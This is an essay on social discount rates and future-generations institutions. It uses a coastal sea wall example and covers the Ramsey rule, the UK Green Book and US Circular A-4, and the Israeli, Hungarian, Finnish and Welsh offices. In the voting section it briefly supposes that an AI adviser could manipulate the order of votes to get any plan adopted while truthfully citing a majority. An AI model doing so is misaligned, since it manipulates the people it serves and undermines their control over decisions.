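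Players in the pool game gave up real gains for strangers, so concern for the future doesn't come only from how a question is worded. But the wording has a large effect on how much people say they will pay, so the city should choose it before seeing any answers. The question should include the price, the date when the wall starts to matter and the guarantee that the money will go to the wall.

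## How the discount rate decides which policies pass

However much residents care about the people of 2076, a government that compares costs with benefits has to express that concern as a percentage. Economists usually start from the Ramsey rule, which takes its name from Frank Ramsey, although he thought pure time preference indefensible:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the social discount rate, δ is pure time preference, and g is the yearly growth in the average person's consumption, after inflation. Eta (η) measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. A given sum is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

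The rule combines two reductions in the value of a future pound. After t years of growth at rate g, people are (1 + g)^t times as rich, so an extra pound does them less good, by a factor of (1 + g)^(ηt). Pure time preference reduces the pound's weight by a further factor of (1 + δ)^t. When g and δ are small, the two reductions together are close to a single discount rate of δ + ηg.

Growth can also be negative. If the rising sea made everyone 1% poorer each year, a δ of 0.1% and an η of 1 would give an r of −0.9%. Damage of 1,000 million a century from now would then count as about 2,470 million today.

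### Stern, Nordhaus and a wall for 2126

The coastal city could also consider a longer-lasting wall that costs 100 million now and prevents 1,000 million of damage in 2126. The Stern Review set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which makes r 1.4%. Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and a g of about 2%, which makes r about 5.5%. At Stern's rate, preventing the damage is worth 249 million today, so the city should build the wall. At Nordhaus's rate it is worth about 5 million, so building the wall would waste nearly all of the 100 million.

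The wall breaks even at a discount rate of about 2.3%. It passes at 2%, where the benefit is worth 138 million, and fails at 3%, where the benefit is worth 52 million.

Pure time preference is only part of the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus, though people often describe it as the whole. Each of the middle rows of the table replaces one of Stern's numbers with Nordhaus's.

| Assumptions | r | Value today of 1,000 million in 2126 (millions) | Better option |
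|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 1.4% | 249 | Build |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's g | 2.1% | 125 | Build |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's η | 2.7% | 70 | Don't build |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's δ | 2.8% | 63 | Don't build |
| Nordhaus | 5.5% | 5 | Don't build |

Changing either δ or η is enough to stop the wall from passing. A cabinet that told its adviser to count all generations equally would have set δ but not η.

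Stern chose δ and η largely on ethical grounds, while Nordhaus chose them so that the rule matched the returns people actually earn on capital.

One argument for the market approach is that the city could invest the money instead. At 5.5% a year above inflation, 100 million would grow to about 21 billion in a century, though Parfit's objection that the victims might never be paid still applies.

Market returns also can't show how much people discount a benefit just because it comes later. With growth of 2%, a δ of 0.1% and an η of 2.7 give the same 5.5% as Nordhaus's numbers. And there are many market returns to choose from. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the British Treasury, put the yield on long-dated government bonds at about 2% above inflation and the extra return on British shares at about 5 points. The wall is worth 138 million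 at the bond rate and about 1 million at the share rate of 7%. Somebody has to judge which of these investments a sea wall resembles, and they can't do that from market data alone.

### How far the experts agree

In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked roughly 200 economists who had published on discounting what discount rate governments should use for long-term projects without risk. The answers ranged from 0% to 10%, with a mean of 2.3% and a median of 2%. Despite this spread, more than three-quarters of the economists found 2% acceptable, and 92% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%.

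That is surprising agreement for such an old argument, but it doesn't settle whether to build the wall. As the rate rises from 1% to 3%, the value of preventing the damage falls from 370 million to 52 million, and the break-even rate lies within that range. The economists also disagreed about the reasons for their rates. Their most common answer for δ was zero, while the mean was 1.1%, and most recommended a rate different from the one the Ramsey rule gives with their own numbers.

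Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) surveyed philosophers and gave the result in their title, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. Philosophers might have been expected to favour much lower discount rates than economists, since so many reject pure time preference.

For their 2026 review, Freeman and Groom also surveyed a wide range of people with an interest in British policy. The responses were consistent with a rate of about 2% for risk-free projects, and respondents strongly favoured lower rates for more distant years. Many expected consumption growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. Freeman and Groom also co-wrote the 2018 survey with two others, so its result and their recommendation to the Treasury are less independent than they look.

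### When residents want different rates

An adviser that serves present citizens cannot replace the experts' discount rate with the public's own, because the public does not have one.

Suppose half the city discounts at 1% a year and the other half at 5%, and the adviser averages the weights the two halves give to each future year. With continuous discounting at rate r, a benefit t years away has a weight of e^(−rt). At ten years, the weights are 0.905 and 0.607, and their average of 0.756 corresponds to a rate of 2.8%. At a hundred years, the weights are 0.368 and 0.007, and their average of 0.187 corresponds to a rate of only 1.7%. The rate falls because the impatient half gives almost no weight to benefits that far away, so the average depends almost entirely on the patient half.

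The averaged weights make the 2126 wall worth 187 million, so the adviser recommends it. If the adviser averaged the two rates instead, it would get 3% and value the wall at about 50 million. Both methods treat the two halves of the city equally.

Another awkward result of averaging the weights is that the adviser's recommendation can change simply because time passes. Say the city sets up a flood reserve that will hold 100 million in 2076. The city could spend it then, or leave it for ten more years and have 125 million. In 2026 the adviser recommends waiting, because under the joint weights 125 million in 2086 is worth 37 million and 100 million in 2076 is worth 34 million. In 2076 the adviser applies the same method again, but the 125 million is now ten years away and worth only 94 million, so the adviser recommends spending the 100 million at once.

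Nobody in the city has changed their mind. The patient half wanted to wait all along, and the impatient half always wanted to spend.

Jackson and Yariv (2015) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that this problem is general. They considered people who each discount at a constant rate and share the same stream of benefits, such as protection from a sea wall. If their rates differ at all, any way of combining their preferences must be time-inconsistent, unless it follows one person or sometimes rejects what everyone prefers. A time-inconsistent group will sometimes want to reverse its earlier plans even though it has learned nothing new.

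An adviser told to follow the public's discount rate therefore has to give something up. It could adopt one resident's rate, perhaps the median, in which case everyone else's rate would matter only for determining the median.

The adviser could use the average rate of 3%, which never leads to reversals but can reject a scheme that everybody wants. For example, a scheme might bring the city 60 million now, cost it 600 million in 2076 and bring it 1,000 million in 2126. The patient half values this at 64 million because of the large final gain. The impatient half values it at 17 million because the later amounts hardly count. At 3%, the scheme has a net loss of 24 million.

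Another way to avoid reversals is to fix the averaged weights in 2026 and never recalculate them. By 2076 the patient view would have 88% of the influence, even if the city was still evenly split, and residents would live with weights that someone chose before most of them were born. The adviser could instead keep recalculating and accept the reversals, since elections arguably exist to let voters change policy.

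Voting doesn't avoid the problem either. Jackson and Yariv also showed that when voters have different discount rates, majorities can prefer one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The table shows how three residents might value three plans, in millions.

| Resident | Plan A: 10 now and 36 in 2076 | Plan B: 42 in 2051 | Plan C: 20 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs all dates equally | 46 | 42 | 20 |
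| Halves the weight every 25 years | 19 | 21 | 20 |
| Counts only the present | 10 | 0 | 20 |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the city votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the plan that enters last always wins. An adviser that sets the order of the votes could get any of the three plans adopted and truthfully report that a majority chose it.

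### Britain cuts its rate to 3%

Governments mostly avoid these difficulties by publishing an official rate. Britain's appears in the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending. In 2026 the rate had its first large change in over twenty years.

In February 2026 HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* still put the rate at 3.5%. Officials had calculated it by adding a δ of 0.5%, growth of 2% (the average for 1949 to 1999) multiplied by an η of 1, and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. The rate fell to 3% in years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that. Since 2018, HM Treasury had limited calculations to 125 years.

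Before 2003 the Treasury took a market approach, using the return that money would have earned in the private sector as its discount rate. Freeman and Groom trace the rate's history to the early 1970s, when the Treasury worried about the low returns of nationalised industries, which had little to do with future generations.

HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* called for a new review of the discount rate so that projects with long-term benefits would be assessed fairly. Most respondents to that new review's survey wanted to keep a rate based on welfare. CETEx, a research centre, took the same position in its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*.

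Freeman and Groom agreed, and updated the numbers. They kept δ at 0.5%, raised η to 1.25 and cut growth to 1.5%. They also subtracted half a point for rare disasters, because the chance of a deep slump is a reason to save more now:

0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

They compared this result with bond yields, their survey and other countries' guidance before settling on 2%. This caution seems justified, because the ranges they consider plausible for the four inputs allow anything from 0% to about 3.1%. Preventing the damage in 2126 would be worth 1,000 million at 0% and 46 million at the highest rate.

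They added a risk premium of 1 point to the 2% because most public projects, such as railways, are more useful when the country is doing well, which is also when extra money does people less good. The welfare-based method supported a premium of about 0.5 points and market data supported 1.9, so 1 point is a compromise. The choice matters a good deal because the wall passes at a flat 2% and fails at a flat 3%.

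Their proposed rate also falls over time, to 2.5% from year 31 and 2.25% from year 76, because long-run growth is uncertain. This uncertainty has much the same effect as disagreement among residents. If the economy might grow slowly for a very long time, the low discount rates that go with slow growth eventually dominate the average. British consumption data since 1830 supported a smaller fall than the one in the old schedule.

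The schedule therefore discounts a benefit in 2126 at 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for the next 45 and 2.25% for the last 25. The wall still fails on this schedule, although its value rises to 78 million, from 51 million on the old one.

A separate schedule of discount rates would let the wall pass. Freeman and Groom recommend rates starting at 1.5% for projects with "significant social insurance properties", which protect society in its worst times, such as pandemic preparation. At those rates, the wall is worth 339 million. The Treasury would have to agree to each exception.

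Whether the wall would qualify is debatable. A flood in one city of an otherwise prosperous country probably wouldn't. But if the sea has flooded many cities by 2126 and made the whole country poorer, the wall will pay off when people most need it. An adviser would have to judge which of these futures the wall is for.

The government accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, and promised to review the rate every five years. On 4 September 2026 Parashuraman reported for Reuters that the Treasury would cut the rate to 3%, to give transport, housing and social infrastructure projects a "fairer hearing". The finance minister, John Healey, confirmed the cut in the October Budget.

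A lower rate can also count against spending, because it makes distant costs look larger as well as distant benefits. In UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), an opposition member asked how the new rate affected the total cost of the Chagos deal, a 99-year agreement under which Britain pays Mauritius. The minister, Uma Kumaran, replied that the payments were still worth £101 million a year in today's money, and that only the rate used to calculate their present value had changed. If the payments were level and each rate applied for the full 99 years, cutting the rate from 3.5% to 3% would raise their present value from about £2.8 billion to about £3.2 billion.

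### The United States goes back to 2003

American policy moved in the opposite direction. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations in Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, OMB told agencies to use two discount rates, 3% based on returns on government bonds and 7% based on returns on private capital. In November 2023 it replaced these with a default of 2%. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that OMB used almost the same method as in 2003 with newer data, so the change was less radical than it looked.

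Small technical choices still mattered. OMB's draft of April 2023 had a rate of 1.7%, according to Xie, in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023), which covers federal programmes, gets the same 2% as the final circular by taking 1.7% from bond yields and adding 0.3 points for using a different measure of inflation. Adding those 0.3 points lowers the value of the 2126 wall from 185 million to 138 million, and few ministers would think to ask about it.

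OMB planned to update the default every three years, and the appendix from OMB (2023) was to remain valid until a new one appeared in 2026. But in January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked the circular and brought back the 2003 version.

Britain and the United States now share a headline rate of 3%, after Britain lowered its rate and the United States raised its own. But the American 3% is an old estimate of what safe bonds pay, while the British 3% combines a 2% rate for safe benefits with a premium for risk.

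The United States uses other rates for other decisions. In January 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* announced a rate of 3.25% for federal water and land projects. This is probably the official rate that best fits a sea wall. The table applies each government's rates to the 100 million wall for 2126.

| Official rates | Value of damage prevented (millions) | Result |
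|---|---|---|
| Britain, before the 2026 change | 51 | Fails |
| Britain, standard rates proposed by Freeman and Groom | 78 | Fails |
| Britain, social insurance rates proposed by Freeman and Groom | 339 | Passes |
| US regulations, 2% (2023 circular) | 138 | Passes |
| US regulations, 3% and 7% (2003 circular, now back in force) | 52 and 1 | Fails |
| US water projects, 3.25% | 41 | Fails |

### What an adviser inherits from official guidance

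British officials have little choice about the discount rate, because HM Treasury's *The Green Book* is mandatory for government departments that propose significant spending, and many English local authorities also require it. An AI adviser working for them would presumably have to use it too. If the 2126 sea wall cost 70 million instead of 100 million, it would fail at Britain's old rates but pass at the standard rates that Freeman and Groom propose. Switching rates would therefore reverse the adviser's recommendation, even though the sea, the engineering and the residents' wishes had not changed.

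The discount rate can also change inside the software that analysts use. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) COBRA tool estimates the health benefits of cleaner air. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that after the executive order, the EPA stopped using the 2% rate with the tool and removed a link to the guidance specifying it. Someone who ran the same clean-air policy through COBRA before and after the change would get a smaller benefit the second time, and might not know why. An AI adviser that uses such tools would carry the change into its advice.

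An AI adviser could also pick up the wrong official rate. OMB (2026) published new discount rates in March, but only for lease-or-buy decisions and for finding the cheapest way to reach a fixed goal. OMB warns that they don't apply to regulations or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment. An adviser that searched for the latest American discount rate could easily find these and use them by mistake in a cost-benefit analysis of a sea wall.

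Assuming that a benefit's value will grow over time has the same effect as lowering the discount rate, and even someone who checks the rate can miss it. Britain has used a rate of 1.5% for health, on the grounds that growing wealth doesn't make health less valuable. Freeman and Groom would instead use the standard rate and let the monetary value of health rise by about 2% a year, which gives nearly the same result. They would treat scarce natural goods similarly. If the 1,000 million in the wall example is damage at today's values, and those values rise by 1.5% a year, the loss in 2126 is about 4,430 million. At a discount rate of 3%, that loss is worth 231 million today, so the wall passes.

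Freeman and Groom also recommend that officials use only one discount rate for each project and stop testing how results change under other rates, because a present value should reflect the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. This would make it harder for a department to choose a rate that suits its favourite project. But it conflicts with having an adviser show ministers several time horizons, and it would end a test that matters for the wall. Under the guidance they reviewed, officials appraised very long-term projects with a δ of zero as well as 0.5%. Subtracting that half point from every rate in the proposed standard schedule raises the wall's value from 78 million to about 127 million, which is enough for it to pass.

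For projects that span generations, the two economists would have officials list the costs and benefits year by year without discounting, so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately. For the wall, ministers would see a cost of 100 million in 2026 and a benefit of 1,000 million in 2126, next to the benefit's present value of 78 million and a recommendation not to build.

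## Future-generations offices in Israel and Hungary

A discount rate gives unborn people a weight in a calculation, but nobody to argue for them. Since the 1990s, some democracies have set up future-generations offices, public bodies whose job is to speak for people not yet born. These offices are probably the closest human equivalent of an AI adviser that counts the unborn in their own right, and politicians have closed several of them.

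### How the offices differ

Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, compared 25 such bodies in 17 democracies. Nine were independent guardians, often a single commissioner chosen for expertise and usually barred from holding any other political post. Six were internal bodies made up of sitting politicians or officials. The other ten were councils that brought together groups such as employers, unions, environmentalists and scientists. By 2022 only 16 of the 25 were still running: four guardians, four internal bodies and eight councils.

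Nearly all of these bodies could publish advice, but few could require a response. Belgium's government must give reasons when it rejects the federal council's recommendations. Only Israel's commissioner could delay a bill, and only Hungary's ombudsman could go to court. The table compares these two with the deputy who replaced Hungary's ombudsman and with Finland's parliamentary committee.

| Body | Who serves | Strongest power | Years |
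|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commissioner | One expert, appointed by the Speaker of parliament | Time to prepare an opinion before a committee debates a bill | 2001–2006 |
| Hungary's ombudsman | One environmental lawyer, elected by parliament | Blocking official decisions that threaten severe environmental damage, and going to court | 2008–2011 |
| Hungary's deputy ombudsman | One deputy under a general ombudsman | Investigating, if the general ombudsman agrees | Since 2012 |
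| Finland's Committee for the Future | 17 members of parliament | Advice | Since 1993 |

Rose scored each body on its formal powers, its access to government and its legal basis. The two highest-scoring bodies, the Israeli commissioner and the Hungarian ombudsman, have closed, and so have the four lowest-scoring. If nine of the 25 had closed by chance, the two strongest would both have been among them about 12% of the time (9/25 × 8/24 = 0.12), and the four weakest would all have been among them about 1% of the time. Rose's figures are therefore, if anything, a stronger warning against weak offices than against powerful ones, although one of the weak ones, in Wales, was always a stopgap. The scores also measure what an office was allowed to do, which may differ a good deal from what it did.

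### Should an office propose laws or block them?

Tremmel (2021), in *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, argues that these offices should be "proposers, not preventers". An office could put bills before parliament, and elected members would pass or reject them. Tremmel thinks that an unelected body with the power to block laws, which includes a right to delay bills, would invite the charge of dictatorship. It would also add another veto to systems that already have courts, second chambers and sometimes presidents with one, at a time when climate change calls for quick decisions.

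Tremmel admits that parliaments would send most of the office's bills to committees, where they would go no further, but hopes that a few would win over the press and some far-sighted members. Such an office could get the sea wall onto the agenda. It would be much less able to stop a harmful plan, such as burying leaky waste under the lower city, because it could only propose a better law and hope that members passed it in time.

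The right to propose also works best when there are few proposals. A commissioner with a small staff can draft a few bills a year, whereas an AI adviser could draft hundreds in a day. Parliament would have to limit how many it accepted for consideration or ignore most of them.

### Israel's commissioner

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created its commissioner for future generations in March 2001. According to the notes to the law, politicians sometimes deal with their voters' current problems and hope that another government will have to handle later ones. The Knesset Commission for Future Generations described the law and its own working methods in a paper that the World Future Council posted in 2016.

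Candidates had to have been out of active politics for the previous two years. A panel of three Knesset members and three academics drew up a shortlist, and the Speaker appointed Shlomo Shoham to a five-year term. Shoham was a judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee.

The Knesset had to send Shoham every bill. If he declared that a bill mattered to future generations, the committee handling it had to invite him to its debate and give him "reasonable time" to collect data and write an opinion. A summary of the opinion then went to the full Knesset with the bill. He could also demand documents from ministries, local authorities and state companies, unless a minister judged that releasing them would endanger security, foreign relations or public safety.

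The law gave Shoham no veto, although Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024) describe his power as an effective one in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*. Members could read his opinion and vote the other way. His leverage came from the clause about reasonable time, which mattered most for the budget. In a passage that Tremmel quotes, Shoham explained that the Knesset has to dissolve itself and face an election if it fails to pass a budget. Asking for two more weeks at the wrong moment could therefore have put every member's seat at risk.

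Shoham rarely used this power, because openly delaying bills would have antagonised everybody. When he did use it, he worked behind the scenes, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017). It is therefore hard to say which bills he slowed. If a committee agreed on amendments with him beforehand, he did not have to submit an opinion, so there may be less evidence of his most successful interventions.

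Some of the work was public. Shoham sat on the steering committee for a compulsory pension law, after bad forecasts had left Israel's pension funds in deficit. He promoted a bill to protect the Mediterranean coast, and Rose reports that he reviewed or initiated dozens of bills on subjects including education and preventive healthcare. The commission said it had the authority to initiate bills, though the 2001 law mentions only opinions, reports and advice. Shoham tried to leave future people as wide a range of choices as possible, and did not claim to know exactly what they would want. His approach is close to Thompson's idea of a trustee who protects later citizens' power to decide.

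The office therefore did not override the majority. It could cost members time and perhaps embarrass them, but they kept every vote.

An AI adviser would gain little from the same clause. Shoham needed time to gather data and write, but a system that does both in minutes would have no grounds for asking a committee to wait. If a parliament wanted its adviser to be able to delay bills, it would have to grant that power explicitly.

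### Why the Knesset abolished the office

The Speaker could dismiss Shoham only for misconduct, permanent incapacity or a serious criminal conviction, and only after a hearing. These protections did not prevent the Knesset from leaving the post empty when his term ended in 2006, although the law called for a successor to be appointed before then. By 30 October the head of the governing coalition, Avigdor Yitzhaki, was asking for an early debate on a bill to abolish the post, according to the agenda in the Knesset House Committee's *פרוטוקול מס' 45 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2006).

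Knesset members complained about the cost and said the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member, quoted by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, thought the commission had confused providing facts with "determining morally what is good and what is bad". A cabinet could make the same complaint about an AI adviser with a hidden discount rate.

The post was still empty in November 2010, when the Knesset House Committee debated another bill to abolish it. The minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2010), are the best evidence of what members disliked about the post. Moshe Gafni, one of the bill's two sponsors, complained that legal advisers, the state comptroller and the Supreme Court already restricted elected members, and saw the commissioner as one more unelected restriction. He insisted that the dispute had nothing to do with the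 environment, since he always voted for environmental laws. He thought members should consider future generations themselves, with help from the Knesset's research centre. Gafni also argued that the Knesset was breaking its own law by leaving the post empty and so should repeal the law, although filling the post would also have ended the breach.

Rachel Adatto, from the opposition party Kadima, supported abolition for a milder reason. She thought the office might have suited 2001, but the Knesset now had many environmentally minded members and the country had a strong environment ministry. Dov Khenin, who opposed the bill, replied that the research centre supplies information but does not argue for a long-term view. He pointed out that members had been free to reject the commissioner's advice and had sometimes done so.

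Shoham told the committee that he would not mind losing the clause that let him delay bills. The Knesset abolished the office anyway, through a 2010 amendment, according to the notes to a later bill to revive it (Knesset, *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ב–2021*, 2021).

This suggests that the power to delay was not the whole problem, which raises a difficulty for Tremmel's remedy. Gafni objected to unelected officials telling members how to do their work, and an official who only proposed laws might have annoyed him nearly as much. However, Shoham made his offer four years after the post became vacant, so it shows little about whether a weaker office would have survived in 2006. Gafni also spent much of his speech on the courts, and the commissioner may have been an easy target in a larger quarrel. Members of both the coalition and the opposition backed abolition, so one party's grudge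 is unlikely to explain it.

The five members who proposed reviving the office in December 2021 left out the right to reasonable time. Their bill would instead have required the notes to each new bill to state its effects on future generations.

### Hungary's ombudsman

Shoham told the Knesset committee that Hungary had set up its own office because of Israel's experience. The Hungarian office had a narrower subject and much stronger powers than Israel's. Its first holder, Sándor Fülöp, took office in 2008 with the task of protecting the constitutional right to a healthy environment.

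Most of the work began with complaints from the public. Jones and colleagues report over 200 substantive cases a year, many of them successful. Fülöp could call for an end to activities that damaged the environment, with police support, and could stop officials from enforcing a decision that would cause severe damage. He could also bring lawsuits or join other people's. He had less power over legislation than over ministries and companies. Shoham could hold up a bill, but Fülöp could only comment on proposed laws and speak in parliament's debates.

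Fülöp's own list of successes, which Tremmel quotes, includes thousands of hectares of green land around Hungarian cities and the defeat of a Ministry of Defence plan to put a NATO radar on a hill in Pécs, a city of about 160,000 people. Fülöp said he was concerned about the radar's strong and long-lasting radiation. Shoham could not have taken up the issue in Israel, because the law there put defence outside his remit.

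It is less clear that Fülöp overrode the ministry. He credited a method of "clarification and networking", which sounds more like persuasion and alliance-building than compulsion, though he added that the office's opponents might see it differently. He could also sue, which makes persuasion easier.

Fülöp's most controversial case involved a private developer who wanted to build a 50-megawatt power plant at Szerencs, in the buffer zone around the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage Site. Fülöp used every legal means he had to prevent it. But the plant would have burned biomass, a renewable fuel, and Tremmel asks whether future Hungarians would gain more from renewable energy or from an unspoilt landscape. An AI adviser with a δ of zero would face the same difficulty, because giving later people equal weight does not show which of two good things they would prefer.

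Only living people can file complaints. Residents of Pécs who feared the radar and people who liked the green land around their cities had their own reasons to want Fülöp to win, so in these cases he was mostly siding with some present citizens against a ministry or a developer. The sea wall is a harder case because most present voters oppose it, and we can learn little from Fülöp's best-known victories about how his office would have fared against a majority of the public.

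### From ombudsman to deputy

In 2011 the right-wing party Fidesz, newly in power, drafted a new constitution that combined Hungary's separate ombudsmen into a single office. The ombudsman for future generations became a deputy in that office from 2012. The deputy has a much smaller budget than the earlier office had, cannot open an investigation without the general ombudsman's agreement, and has to go through the general ombudsman to reach the government. The deputy also lacks the earlier office's power to go to court.

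Jones and colleagues think Fülöp's interventions against the government and private interests had probably created political pressure to weaken the office. Fülöp said that saving green land had made the office unpopular with property speculators, whom he described as strong allies of several parties.

But the reform also took away the independence of the ombudsman for ethnic minorities, who had not stopped any power plants, so Fidesz may simply have wanted fewer independent watchdogs. In that case, Fülöp's office would probably have lost its status whatever he had done, though the depth of the cuts could still reflect anger at him. The office's place in the constitution did not protect it, because the new majority replaced the constitution.

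The deputy's post still existed in 2022, ten years after it began, whereas the original office lasted about three years. Marcel Szabó, a law professor, held the post from 2012 to 2016 and then joined the Constitutional Court. Another law professor, Gyula Bándi, succeeded him. According to Tremmel, Rose ranked even the reduced office among the most powerful of its kind in the world in 2017, but this mainly reflects how weak most of the others are. Because the deputy needs permission to investigate, the office is unlikely to stop another project like the radar.

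Israel and Hungary are only two cases, and the causes seem to differ. In Israel, members of several parties resented an official who interfered in their own work, even though he had little formal power over it. In Hungary, a single party rebuilt much of the state and demoted an official who had made powerful enemies. Another possible factor, Tremmel suggests, is that neither office had a good enough answer to the objection that nobody knows what future people will want.

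### Finland's Committee for the Future

Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future has outlasted both the Israeli and Hungarian offices. Parliament set it up in 1993, and its 17 members come from all parties in proportion to their seats. Every four years it responds to a government report on the country's future. It also assesses new technologies and advises other committees, and its work often looks 20 to 50 years ahead. It cannot delay a bill, act on complaints or take anyone to court.

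Jones and colleagues credit it with substantial influence, because it has shaped parliament's agenda and governments have tended to adopt its responses to their reports. This evidence is fairly weak, since a government can accept a report about the year 2060 without spending anything.

Gafni's complaint about unelected officials would not apply to Finland's committee, whose members are elected. That probably helps explain why the committee has lasted. It also began with broad cross-party support, in a country that already had a tradition of research on the future. Its lack of blocking power may not explain its survival, since Switzerland and Liechtenstein also had internal bodies without a veto, and both bodies have closed.

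The Finnish design might suit an AI adviser. The adviser would supply forecasts over several time horizons, and the committee's members would decide which ones to press on the government. They could keep the sea wall on parliament's agenda for years, but if 60% of voters still opposed it, the members would have to face those voters at the next election.

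## The Welsh commissioner for future generations

The Welsh parliament, now called the Senedd, created the post of commissioner for future generations through the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. The commissioner cannot delay a bill, as Israel's could, or take the government to court, as Hungary's ombudsman could. Sophie Howe became the first commissioner in 2016, and Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023. Since 2016, Welsh governments have cancelled a motorway and lowered the speed limit on most urban streets. Admirers of the Act tend to give it some of the credit, but the commissioner's own influence on either decision is harder to establish.

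### What the Act requires

The Act applies to 55 public bodies, including the Welsh ministers, local councils and health boards, as well as 12 local partnership boards and many town and community councils, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). Each body must set objectives that help to achieve seven goals, which describe a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities, a vibrant culture and a thriving Welsh language. "Resilient" refers mainly to healthy ecosystems. A body has to work towards all seven goals, so even a highways department must help to keep ecosystems healthy.

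Public bodies must also follow five ways of working. They have to think about the long term, prevent problems from arising or getting worse, consider how their objectives affect one another, collaborate with other bodies and involve the people their decisions affect.

The goals can conflict, since a new road might help the economy but damage a wetland. The Act contains no formula for weighing one goal against another, no discount rate and no time horizon in years. Under official guidance on the Act, public bodies should look at least 10 years ahead and preferably 25. For a council deciding in 2026, 25 years ends in 2051, about two decades before the sea wall would make much difference. A council could therefore follow the guidance and never consider the flood, although flood engineers would presumably look further.

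The commissioner can advise public bodies, encourage good practice and monitor how well each body meets its objectives. The commissioner's strongest power is to formally review how a body takes account of the long-term effects of its actions. The review can lead to recommendations, and the body must take reasonable steps to follow them unless it has a good reason not to or chooses a different course. It must also publish its response. If a Welsh city refused to build the sea wall, Walker could review the decision and recommend building it. The council could then publish its reasons for disagreeing and still not build the wall.

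The First Minister, who leads the Welsh Government, appoints the commissioner, and ministers are among the bodies the commissioner monitors. The seven-year term gives the commissioner some protection because it is longer than a normal parliament.

### Can anyone enforce it?

In 2019, campaigners tried to use the Act to stop Neath Port Talbot council from closing a secondary school in the Afan valley. A High Court judge refused to let the challenge proceed. Emerging Europe's *Who speaks for tomorrow?* quotes the judge as calling the Act "vague, general and aspirational". On this reading, the Act sets broad targets for the benefit of the public as a whole, and individuals can't take a council to court for missing them.

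A refusal of this kind carries less authority than a full judgment. Another court might be stricter with a body that skipped one of the Act's specific steps, such as publishing its objectives, but its ruling would only force the body to publish them. A court would be much less likely to decide that a council had struck the wrong balance between present and future pupils, because the Act leaves that balance to the council.

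In practice, the Act works mainly through persuasion and embarrassment. Unlike the commissioner, an AI adviser in the same position could comment on every decision by all 55 bodies, but it would have less power to embarrass anyone. Ministers would probably find it easier to ignore one of hundreds of automated objections a year than a commissioner who criticises them on the morning news.

### The M4 relief road

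The M4 motorway links south Wales with England and narrows at Newport to pass through the Brynglas Tunnels. The tunnels opened in 1967, were designed for 30,000 vehicles a day and now regularly carry more than 75,000, according to Peters in *Plaid rules out Newport M4 relief road as minister promises ‘balanced package’*. Officials first proposed a relief road in the early 1990s. The version that came closest to construction, the black route, was a 14-mile, six-lane motorway south of the city. It would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a low-lying area of drainage ditches with several legally protected wildlife sites.

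The Welsh Government kept promoting this road after the Act came into force. Howe opposed the road, and in 2018 she commissioned research into what else the government could do with the £1.4 billion it might cost. One of the resulting reports, NEF Consulting's *Alternative Transport Options for South Wales* (2018), considered a combination of road improvements, public transport, walking and cycling. It also raised doubts about whether the process that led to the black route was compatible with the Act.

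By then two independent inspectors had heard evidence for and against the road over 83 sitting days of a public inquiry. The Welsh Government marked the inquiry's close in its *Written Statement M4 Corridor around Newport Project Public Inquiry Update* (2018). The inspector's report found a "compelling case" for building the road and concluded that it would offer at least sound value for money. It considered 28 alternatives and rejected all but an extra slip road at a service station.

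On 4 June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road anyway. *Black route blocked* (2019), by the parliament's research service, Senedd Research, attributes his decision to cost and environmental damage. The estimated cost had risen to £1.57 billion in 2019 prices, although an earlier First Minister had said in 2015 that it would be "nowhere near" £1 billion. The government had already spent £114 million developing the plans.

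Drakeford did not dispute that the road was good value. He thought the government could not afford it, because ministers had decided in April of that year that the spending would do unacceptable harm to their other priorities. The sea wall could be rejected for the same reason. A project can pass a cost-benefit test at any reasonable discount rate and still be turned down because hospitals and schools need the same money this year.

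On the environment, Drakeford and the inspector disagreed about the facts as well as about values. The inspector thought that new ditches and converted farmland would leave the Levels larger and in better ecological condition "in the medium term". Drakeford expected permanent damage, and said he gave environmental harm more weight than the inspector had. He would have refused the road on this ground even if the government could have afforded it. Both men were considering effects well after construction, so a longer time horizon would not have settled the argument. An AI adviser with a δ of zero could have supported either of them, depending on how well it expected the new ditches to work.

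Howe welcomed the cancellation as a "brave decision". Emerging Europe credits her office with stopping the motorway, which overstates its role. Drakeford had the legal power to decide, and he overrode the inspector's recommendation. The government had promised elected members a binding vote on whether to fund the road if he approved it. The commissioner could not have prevented his decision or the vote.

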